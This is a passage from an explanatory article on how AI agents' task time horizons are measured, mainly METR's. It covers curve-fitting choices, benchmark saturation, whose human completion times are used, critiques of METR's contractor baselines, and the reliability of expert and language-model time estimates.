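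The slope is much less certain when the evaluator fits it to a short period. For models released in 2024 alone, the first version of the paper gave a doubling time of 104 days and the current version gives 143, while the estimate for the whole period barely changed. Even so, progress seems to have accelerated. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of roughly four months across 18 frontier models, using isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never increases as tasks get longer. Anyone quoting a doubling time should therefore give the period it covers, since seven months and four months can both be right for different periods.

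### How much the choice of curve matters

In a research note from March 2026, METR examined how much its horizons depended on details of the fit. It had just found a mistake in its calculation, which until 3 March had penalized large values of the slope β. Such penalties, known as regularization, are often used to stop a fit from reacting too strongly to a few observations, but METR had no good reason to push the slopes towards zero. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

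A small change in slope can have such a large effect because a strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite. The data therefore determine the upper part of its curve but do little to constrain where it falls to 50%. If a model's curve passes through 80% success at one hour, it reaches 50% at 5.7 hours with β = 0.8 and at 7.2 hours with β = 0.7. For weak models, most of the data come from tasks longer than the horizon, so the penalty tended to make their 50% horizons too short.

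A second problem concerned very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail at a task of a few seconds or minutes, but models occasionally do. The fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so these failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model it had measured. It changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

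A measure of ability should not fall when a model makes fewer mistakes, so METR tried several ways to make the fit less sensitive to mistakes. One was to multiply every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task carried some risk of failure. METR chose this figure partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100. Another was to use a curve that approaches 100% much more slowly. METR also tried minimising squared errors, which limits the penalty for a confident but wrong prediction, and methods that don't assume a particular shape for the curve, such as averaging the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two in length.

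For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many gave longer 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The results generally stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, partly because those intervals were so wide.

To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to a model's results on the others, and checked how well it predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. Estimating separate slopes apparently added more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian later also found that the shared slope did better, on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy.

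If the slope β is the same for every model, so is 4^(−1/β), and each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon then gives no information about which models are unusually reliable for their ability. When two models have similar published 50% horizons but different 80% horizons, the difference may well be noise in their slopes. An evaluator who needs to know which model is more reliable should directly compare their success rates on the shorter tasks.

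### Saturation

To locate a horizon, an evaluator needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the model fails. By early 2026, METR's suite had too few tasks that the best models failed. The long tasks that METR added in January made those models' confidence intervals much narrower, but the suite still had no task longer than 30 hours, and the improvement did not last long. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, more than twice the length of the longest task.

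The intervals widen at the end of the range because a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in time. Suppose an evaluator knows a model's success rate on eight-hour tasks only to within 15 percentage points, and β is 0.8. If the measured rate is 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, and the horizon between about 3.7 and 17 hours, a factor of 2.2 in either direction. If the measured rate is 75%, the horizon is about 32 hours, but a true rate of 60% would make it 13 hours and one of 90% would make it 125. The upper limit grows fastest because the curve is nearly flat when success rates are high. The slope is also uncertain, which widens the interval further.

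Individual tasks also have more influence on the result. When METR removed the 34 publicly available tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The RE-Bench tasks are optimisation problems, which the model seems particularly good at, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

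When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it used. Horizons of 20 and 40 hours would both depend largely on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks. An evaluator can still report a lower bound, such as "at least 12 hours", and say that one model did better than another on the same tasks. But more runs won't make the upper limit reliable, because the suite lacks long enough tasks.

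METR responded by building a new suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published updated measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as more open-ended and says that, by METR's estimates, they take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the original doubling time of 207 days. Two more doublings, or about seven months, would take it from a working week to roughly a working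 month. Kwa and colleagues had projected from the long-run trend that a one-month horizon would come no earlier than mid-2028, though they noted that it could come by early 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

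## Choosing whom to time: skill, familiarity and incentives

The invoice bug described earlier takes a contractor three hours and the maintainer 20 minutes. A specialist in accounting software who has never opened this program might need an hour and a half, since only the code would be new. A beginning programmer might need a month or never finish. All these times could be accurate, so the bug's "human time" is undefined until the evaluator specifies what kind of person is being timed.

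These people differ in skill, in knowledge of the subject and in *context*. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that most outside experts lack and the task description omits. For example, a maintainer fixing a bug may remember similar bugs in the same package, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix.

METR's contractors were skilled but had very little context. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR thinks top engineers, such as those at AI developers, would be faster. Even on tasks designed to need little context, the contractors whose recordings Kwa and colleagues watched spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things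 they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding.

A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours for a competent newcomer. An employee who already knows the project might do the same work much faster. Kwa and colleagues point out that new junior engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they contribute economic value, and METR's contractors had less context than an average employee.

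### Contractors and maintainers on METR's own code

The evidence for reading horizons this way comes from a small experiment. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of METR's internal code repositories. METR's staff needed this work done, and the models could not have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, making six tasks in total.

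They recorded how long the maintainers took and had outside contractors attempt the same issues. They also ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, between 5 and 12 times per task. Maintainers graded the contractors' and agents' solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's work. They gave 1 to a solution they could accept as it stood, 0.75 to one with trivial flaws, 0.25 to one that needed minor changes first, and 0 to one that needed fundamental rework.

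Four of the six tasks have times for both groups:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: repair a failing plot | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 1 |
| Issue 8: change a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second job (the contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 1 |
| Issue 11: add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

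The paper's range of 5 to 18 therefore comes from four pairs of times. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the contractor's solution to Issue 8 still needed changes after 113 minutes. The other three ratios each depend on a maintainer's time of only five minutes. If the maintainer had really spent four or six minutes on Issue 1, the ratio would be 20 or 13.5.

The differences between the times vary much less than the ratios. On every task, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer. We would expect this if newcomers needed a little over an hour to get the program running and find their way around the code, whatever the job. If so, a job that takes the maintainer eight hours would take a contractor a little over nine, and the ratio would be close to one. Four tasks are too few to establish this, and on a long project a newcomer would probably keep running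 into new gaps in their knowledge. Even so, a single ratio may not convert maintainers' times into contractors' times at every length.

Issue 11 shows why the contractors' times matched the agents' results better. It was the simplest task for the maintainers, but it took a contractor an hour and a half, and the agents failed to complete it in about 30 runs. The contractors and agents struggled for different reasons, though. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one asked what DVC, a data management program, was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Newcomers' times may therefore stop predicting agents' success once models get better at working in large codebases.

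The maintainer's time is more useful than the contractor's to a team deciding whether to give its own work to an agent. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each solution. At that rate, even an agent that never failed would save them only a minute and a half on a job that takes them five minutes and a contractor more than an hour.

### How the wrong people distort a trend

Suppose an evaluator wants the times of typical contractors, but the people timed are all twice as fast. Every recorded time is then half what it should be. More generally, if each recorded time is *c* times the intended time, each model's horizon is also *c* times what it should be:

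log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂ *c* + log₂(intended horizon).

The term log₂ *c* is the same for every model, so it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope or the doubling time. This is why Kwa and colleagues could say that their forecast of AI doing week-long software tasks within a decade would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which at 207 days each would shift the forecast by just under two years.

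The doubling time does change if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose that

recorded time = *c* · *T*^γ,

where *T* is the intended time. If γ is 1, the error is the same factor at every length. If γ is below 1, long tasks look too short relative to short ones. The horizons follow the same rule:

log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂ *c* + γ · log₂(intended horizon).

If the intended horizon doubles every *D* days, its base-2 logarithm rises by 1 in that time, but the logarithm of the recorded horizon rises by only γ. The recorded horizon therefore takes *D*/γ days to double. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. If γ were 0.8 and 131 days were the true doubling time, the recorded one would be 131/0.8, or about 164 days. If 131 days were the recorded doubling time, the true one would be 131 × 0.8, or about 105 days.

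The evaluator cannot detect this error from the agents' results. Fitting the logistic curve to the distorted times changes its slope from β to β/γ but leaves the predicted success rate for every task unchanged, so the fit is equally good. Detecting the error requires better information about the people who were timed.

γ can fall below 1 if stronger people work on the harder tasks. An evaluator might assign them deliberately so that someone finishes the task. It can also happen by accident when the evaluator discards failed attempts, because the remaining times for a hard task come from the people who were good enough to finish it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, argues that METR's times therefore describe the better contractors rather than the average one.

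The effect would have to be large to matter much over the whole range of tasks. HCAST's tasks range from one minute to 30 hours. For γ to be 0.8 over that range, the people timed on the longest tasks would have to be about 4.5 times as fast, relative to typical contractors, as those timed on the shortest. METR makes a similar argument about its full suite, whose task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the shortest, the measured range would be one doubling shorter, and the estimated doubling time would be only about 8% too long.

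Recent trends are much easier to distort. Growth from one hour to 16 hours is only four doublings, so an error that hid one of them would make the doubling time a third too long. Researchers also guessed the times for most of METR's longest tasks, and a guess depends on whom the researcher imagines doing the task. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cites these guesses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally.

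Timing people who know the code can instead push γ above 1. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has had a few hours with the codebase. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were too low for their contractors, especially on the easiest tasks. This makes early models' horizons too short, so progress looks faster than it was. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. If the human times explained the whole difference, γ would be about 2, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

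The contractor experiment suggests how such a large distortion could arise. Suppose newcomers always need 80 minutes more than maintainers. When an agent's horizon doubles from 90 to 180 minutes in newcomers' time, it rises from 10 to 100 minutes in maintainers' time, which is more than three doublings. When it later doubles from 8 to 16 hours in newcomers' time, it rises from 6 hours 40 minutes to 14 hours 40 minutes in maintainers' time, only slightly more than one doubling. The choice between newcomers and maintainers would then greatly affect the trend among early models but have very little effect on the trend among current ones.

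### Allowing for uncertain human times

METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human time for each task were known exactly. In a reanalysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty in those times, which comes from the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and the rough guesses METR used where nobody had succeeded. The reanalysis carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

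Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. The systematic error mentioned earlier matters much more, because it moves horizons by a factor of 2.3. An agent with a published horizon of two hours might have had a horizon of 52 minutes if METR had hired consistently faster people, or 4.6 hours if it had hired consistently slower ones.

Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%, for the reason derived above. Even if the oldest model's horizon had risen by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the difference would have added only a fifth of a doubling to a series of more than ten doublings.

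ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to do so. The stable doubling time is therefore good evidence against many possible problems, but not this one. Records of who did which task would allow a test, because evaluators could estimate each person's speed by comparing people on shared tasks. An evaluator starting from scratch can make this easier by giving everyone a few of the same tasks and assigning the rest at random among people with the right expertise.

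### The dispute over METR's contractors

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's human times are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 contractors made 563 attempts, about four each, and Witkin estimates that METR got about three successes per task. This estimate is slightly too low for tasks that at least one person completed, but the sample is small either way, and many of the times come from the same people.

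These are good reasons not to describe the results as what "humans" can do. They matter less for the trend, which requires the people timed on short tasks to be comparable to those timed on long ones, but doesn't require the contractors to be typical of all software engineers. Recruiting through personal contacts doesn't guarantee that the two groups are comparable, but neither would a random sample of engineers if only the best finished the long tasks.

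Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. The bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task. The others could earn more by working slowly only if they did not have enough other work. If a task takes three hours on average, a contractor who finishes in that time earns $300 in wages and $150 for succeeding, or $150 an hour, at the rates in METR's recruitment notice. Stretching the work to five hours adds $200, but spending those two hours on another task of the same kind is worth about $300.

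Slow work would make the recorded times too long, but the same payments also gave contractors a reason to give up early, which makes the times too short. We don't know which effect was larger. Paying two groups differently for the same tasks would test this directly. A commenter on the article in the publication Transformer suggested that Witkin write down what a differently paid sample would show and take the predictions to METR or another research group.

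A third complaint is that the contractors lacked context. Witkin uses METR's own comparison of the contractors with its maintainers to argue that the human times are inflated, and that an engineer with more relevant expertise might finish a "five-hour" task in only one hour. This is a fair warning to anyone who uses horizons to measure experts' work, and it agrees with METR's view that horizons describe people with little context.

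Witkin also argues that timing better-qualified people would give a longer doubling time than METR reports, because experts might do long tasks much faster but can't save much time on very short ones. The evidence about familiarity with the code suggests the opposite, since the gap between contractors and maintainers was largest on the shortest tasks. Expertise in the subject may work differently from familiarity, because someone who has to learn how to program a graphics processor could lose many hours on a long task that a specialist would start immediately. To find out, an evaluator would have to time specialists and generalists on the same tasks at several lengths.

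METR did not comment on the article before publication, but it published a response to critics in general by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors. The author agrees that many people overstate the precision of the horizons, and says the team did the least work that would give a robust enough result, because building tasks and timing people were expensive. In the author's view, the paper's most important results were the slope of the long-run trend and the forecast based on it, and the exact horizon of any one model mattered less.

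In the comments at Transformer, a reader objected that the graph clearly contains some signal, so it should change people's views at least a little. Witkin replied that it shouldn't change them at all, but later allowed that the graph is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering. Witkin claims that the noise makes it impossible to say how fast AI is improving.

That criticism is too pessimistic about the long-run trend. Horizons grew about 3,300-fold between GPT-2 and o3. Errors in the human times could account for half of the doublings in that growth only if they made the long tasks look 57 times longer, relative to the short ones, than they really are. The largest gap in the contractor experiment was 19-fold, and ordinary differences between people are far smaller. The criticism is much stronger against precise horizons for individual models and against estimates of how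 much progress has accelerated recently, because both depend on a few long tasks.

### Comparing agents with human success rates

METR uses the same success rate, usually 50%, for tasks of every length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with people at each length instead. The method fits one logistic curve to the results of METR's contractors and another to the agent's. The agent's horizon is the length at which the two curves cross. Up to that length, the agent is more reliable than the contractors.

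GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours, but it outperforms the contractors on tasks shorter than 4.5 hours. At 4.5 hours, their success rates are equal and below 50%. The contractors do better on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

Progress looks much faster on the human-relative horizon, which doubled every 1.9 months, than on the 50% horizon, which doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued exponentially, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030.

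The reason for the change is that a 50% success rate may be the wrong test of whether AI has reached human level. If their curve continued, METR's contractors would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks, and the post questions why an AI should have to succeed at half of them to count as human-level. Under METR's definition, an agent could be better than people at every task length and still have a finite horizon.

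The new measure is extremely sensitive to the human data, however. Let *h* and β be the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and *H* and *B* the same quantities for people. The two curves cross where

log *t* = (β log *h* − *B* log *H*) / (β − *B*).

When the slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the answer becomes enormous. Suppose that people have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.53, and that an agent has a 50% horizon of 290 minutes. The agent's slope then makes an extraordinary difference:

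| Agent's slope | Length at which the curves cross |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 48 hours |
| 0.60 | 34,000 hours |
| 0.56 | 4.6 billion hours |

This happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope was close to the contractors'. Another LessWrong page about the measure, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, is named after the result, which is equivalent to more than 800,000 years. If properly paid people did about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon on the same measure would be 35.9 minutes.

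The proposal treats this as a reason to collect better human data, and argues that the date at which AI overtakes people is much less sensitive to the human success rate. The original post estimates that date with a hyperbolic curve, which can reach infinity at a particular time. With the estimated 22% success rate of METR's contractors on 16-hour tasks, the curve reaches infinity in September 2026. It would do so in December 2026 if people could really manage 50%, and in April 2027 if they could manage 80%. But the post warns that the evidence for a hyperbolic curve depends heavily on which models the analysis includes.

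METR has played down its human success rates because many contractors failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. A contractor who would have needed 16 hours also had little chance of succeeding within the eight-hour limit, so the low success rates on long tasks partly reflect how much time METR was willing to pay for. They can't show that engineers would fail at 97% of month-long projects if employed to finish them.

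The comparison would be more informative with people hired for that purpose. The evaluator would have to match them to the tasks, pay them enough for success that they would not want to give up, and let them continue well beyond the expected time. The evaluator would still have to state the time budget, because people will succeed more often with a week to finish a task than with a day.

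## Using expert estimates and difficulty ratings

METR has only estimates for most of the longest tasks in its suite, and many other evaluators rely entirely on expert judgement. An expert could rate the invoice bug by giving a point estimate (three hours), a time band (one to four hours), a difficulty level (medium), or the skill level a person would need (practitioner).

An evaluator can use a point estimate directly to calculate a time horizon, but must first convert a band to a single number. Levels and skill grades only rank tasks, so the evaluator can report no more than a success rate for each level or grade.

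### The time bands of SWE-bench Verified

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 real software issues, with three assigned to each. Every developer first had to pass a test based on 50 issues that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. The review was mainly meant to remove unfair issues, but the developers also rated difficulty. OpenAI kept as many of the longer issues as it could, but only 45 of the 500 in the final benchmark are rated as taking over an hour.

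OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked developers how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code. The developers had studied the correct solution before answering. That probably makes hard bugs look easy, because the solution shows what to change but not how long someone would need to find it.

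Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from the bands by replacing each band with the geometric mean of its two ends. They also had contractors do six of the tasks to check the ratings. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compares the bands with how much code the correct solutions changed.

| Band | Share of tasks | Value used | Average measured time | Average lines changed |
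|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 3.9 min | 32.9 min (4 tasks) | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 30 min | none | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 120 min | 131.6 min (2 tasks) | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.6% | 480 min | none | – |

The value for the lowest band depends heavily on where the band starts. A value of 3.9 minutes implies a lower end of one minute. A lower end of five minutes would give 8.7 minutes, more than doubling the recorded length of nearly two fifths of the benchmark's tasks.

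The four tasks in the lowest band took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one of them belonged there. The values were too low by a factor of about eight in this band but nearly right for tasks of one to four hours. The error affected weak models' horizons most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and over six minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 had 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 on METR's. Brand and Denain caution that six tasks are only about 1% of the benchmark, and that nobody has reported how well the contractors knew the code. If they knew it less well than the engineer in OpenAI's question, that difference explains part of the gap between the estimated and measured times.

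OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how well the three developers agreed on difficulty, but they agreed poorly on their other ratings. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They found 0.41 for whether an issue's tests were fair and less than 0.25 for whether its description was clear. Researchers usually want at least about 0.67. Seven software engineering researchers then spent 882 hours making the same two judgements about 840 other issues, and their agreement did not reach 0.67 in any week.

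Raters can agree much better about time. For *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a benchmark of software issues that involve images, three of the researchers sorted 100 tasks into OpenAI's four bands. They used the majority's choice, or the middle one if all three differed. Their agreement was 0.78 on a similar scale, but they said afterwards that they had relied heavily on the size of the correct solution. Of the 13 tasks they rated under 15 minutes, 12 had solutions that changed ten lines or fewer, while the solutions to all the tasks they rated over four hours changed at least 186. Raters who all judge by solution size can agree with each other and still underestimate a task whose two-line fix takes a day to find.

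OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect whether the problems were in a model's training data. An issue's time band still estimates how long the work would take a person, but it no longer predicts much about how a model that has memorized the answer will perform.

### Terminal-Bench's rule for what counts as hard

Labels such as "easy" and "hard" mean little outside a benchmark unless its builders define them in terms that outsiders understand. The third version of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, defines its minimum difficulty this way. Its rubric excludes any task that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days, which rules out typical course projects such as writing a simple compiler or operating system.

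In the review process that Bercovich (2026) describes in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, the contributor proposes a task, and a reviewer asks which strong agents have tried it and how they failed. Bercovich recommends running an agent five times and looking for what the failures have in common. If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign where the scoring program required a plain number, the task is hard only in an uninteresting way. Bercovich gives no figure for how often reviewers agree, and admits that their judgement of difficulty may be wrong.

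The reviewers test tasks on agents because difficulty for people can be a misleading guide to difficulty for agents. An agent can compare a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but may get stuck in a text editor that people find simple. However, a standard based on current agents changes whenever agents improve. Many tasks that seemed reasonable for Terminal-Bench's second version would be too easy for the third, so "hard" would not mean the same thing in both. The undergraduate rule is more stable, but it only sets a minimum, so it doesn't separate a task that takes an expert a day from one that takes a month.

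Any time rating has to settle whether waiting counts as working time. In one of Bercovich's own tasks, the agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer, and the installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes. A rater who counts those minutes will give a much longer estimate than one who assumes that the person does something else while waiting.

### The AI Security Institute's skill grades

The UK AI Security Institute grades its hacking tasks by the kind of person who could do them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience, and says that expert tasks typically require more than ten years. Models could complete some apprentice tasks in 2023 and completed their first expert task in 2025. In the institute's tests, the average success rate on apprentice tasks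 rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the time of the report.

A skill grade is meant to capture the expertise that METR tries to factor out of its human times. A specialist with the right training might break a badly designed cipher in 20 minutes, so the task is short but requires an expert. The invoice bug takes a contractor three hours but doesn't need ten years of experience. The grade is more useful for judging whether a model could replace scarce experts, and the time is more useful for judging how long an agent can keep a project going.

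The steps between grades are not equal, so an average over all four would depend on how many tasks of each grade the suite contains. The AI Security Institute avoids this problem by plotting success separately for each grade, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It also times people on some cyber tasks, and it considers human times more objective than other measures of difficulty, although it has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. Someone has to judge how many years of experience a task requires, even though a person's own years are easy to count.

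### How far off the estimates are

In its March 2026 analysis, METR put about 80% of researchers' estimates within roughly a factor of four of a task's true length, and 80% of single baselines within about a factor of three. It measured the error of baselines by comparing successful attempts at the same task. It measured the error of estimates using tasks that a researcher had estimated before anyone completed them under timed conditions.

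METR assumes that the errors are log-normal:

recorded time = true time × e^ε,

where ε follows a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation, or spread, is 0.78 for a single baseline and 1.05 for an estimate. On any bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, which gives

e^(1.28 × 0.78) ≈ 2.7 for a baseline, and

e^(1.28 × 1.05) ≈ 3.8 for an estimate.

If the errors were independent, the average of two estimates would be slightly more accurate than a single baseline, and the average of seven estimates would be about as accurate as the average of four baselines.

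These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the estimates that matter most. METR could check an estimate only if someone had finished the task, but it needs estimates mainly for tasks that nobody finished or tried. It may well be harder to estimate the length of a 20-hour project than a two-hour one. Centring the bell curve on zero also means assuming that researchers guess too high as often as too low, but the lowest band of SWE-bench Verified shows that a group of ratings can be wrong in the same direction.

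### Why the longest tasks look too long

As mentioned earlier, random errors tend to exaggerate the longest tasks, and the effect can be large. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that really take four hours and 20 that really take 16, and the evaluator has only estimates of their lengths. With METR's spread of 1.05, about 9 of the four-hour tasks and 10 of the 16-hour tasks will have estimates of 16 hours or more. Nearly half of the tasks estimated at 16 hours or more will therefore really take four.

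The size of the exaggeration depends on how the evaluator obtained the time. Suppose the true lengths in a suite are log-normal around one hour with a spread of τ, and the recorded times have errors with a spread of *s*. The best guess at a task's true length in hours is then

recorded time^(τ² / (τ² + *s*²)).

If τ is 1.5, a task with an estimate of 16 hours probably takes about 6.4 hours. If four people have completed the task and their geometric mean is 16 hours, *s* is only 0.39, and the best guess is about 13.4 hours.

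Noisy estimates can inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models by overstating task lengths, which gives the models credit for long tasks that are really shorter. The same noise lowers 80% horizons when it understates task lengths. For example, an agent that fails a two-hour task recorded as 20 minutes seems unreliable at short work.

METR tried two corrections. The simpler one capped every recorded time at eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, which would leave Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over ten hours instead of 12. Some horizons stayed above the cap because those models still succeeded at more than half of the longest tasks. METR took this as a sign that a few wildly exaggerated lengths were not responsible for the long horizons. But the cap also reduces the recorded time for tasks that really take 20 hours, and it doesn't correct a six-hour estimate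 for a two-hour task.

The other correction was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. METR multiplied the times by random factors, with λ times the variance already present, and refitted the horizons on 200 such datasets for each value of λ. It then fitted the curve

horizon(λ) = observed horizon × e^(*b*λ).

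The real data correspond to λ = 0. Noise-free data would correspond to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the observed horizon multiplied by e^(−*b*).

For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The result implies that *b* is about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 57% on average. But in individual simulations, adding about as much noise as METR thinks is already there produced anything from no change to a 150% increase. METR can't rule out that the proper correction is zero or as large as 60%.

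The correction also brought the estimates from different curves closer together. Using a single slope for all models, METR had already estimated a shorter horizon for Opus 4.6, about 8 hours 20 minutes, and SIMEX lowered it only to 7 hours 51 minutes. This is another reason to prefer the shared slope, which seems less sensitive to errors in the human times.

A 36% reduction is about two thirds of a doubling, or 12 weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. SIMEX hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so noise may have made the most recent progress look faster than it was. But SIMEX corrects only random errors. If every researcher imagined an unusually fast engineer, all the estimates would be too low, and SIMEX would not correct them.

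### Language models as raters

Language models can rate tasks far more cheaply than people can. Oliva and colleagues put the cost of labelling 1,000 software issues at $5.10 with their automated system, compared with around $100,000 for people. Tests of such ratings from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models can put tasks in roughly the right order but are less reliable at estimating how long the tasks take.

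Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports the best test, which compared estimates with real working times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software jobs to estimate how long each took. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the times that developers had recorded, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The difference was larger for the logarithms of the times, where the correlation was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers, who knew the code. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised Claude's correlation on the logarithms only to 0.48. Claude was much more consistent than accurate. In a separate test on conversations, its estimates from differently worded prompts had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with each other.

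Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones. Liu and colleagues found the same compression when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated SWE-bench Verified, even though the prompts included examples across the expected range. A rater with little information naturally compresses estimates, since a guess near the average is rarely very wrong. This would still distort a trend by making the doubling time look too long, because γ, in the notation used earlier for timing the wrong people, would be below 1.

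On Cybench's hacking challenges, the two models ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Part of the overestimate may arise because Liu and colleagues asked for an expert's completion time but compared the answers with the time of the fastest team in each contest, which is usually much shorter.

The most favourable result comes from METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). GPT-5 read summaries of coding sessions and the code the agent had written, then estimated how long an engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of those by METR's staff, though most were higher, and the logarithms of the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. But there were only 34 comparisons, and the staff's times were also estimates, which are easier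 to match than measured times. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 for a system that the company tuned to estimate engineering hours from sessions with its own agent.

None of these correlations would reveal a constant proportional error, since a rater whose estimates were all double the true times would still have a correlation of 1. The prompt must also make clear whose time the model should estimate. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models to estimate their own completion times, and the better models' typical answers were four to six times too long, closer to the time a person would need. For now, a language model is useful for sorting a large pool of candidate tasks and finding ratings that need a second look, but its estimates should not replace human times until they have been checked against measured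 ones.

### Getting better ratings

An evaluator should first write down what kind of person the raters should imagine, what that person already knows about the project, and whether reading and waiting count toward the time. The raters should see what that person would see and estimate the time in minutes before looking at the solution. They can revise the estimate afterwards, but the evaluator should keep both estimates. A large difference between them suggests that most of the work is finding the solution.

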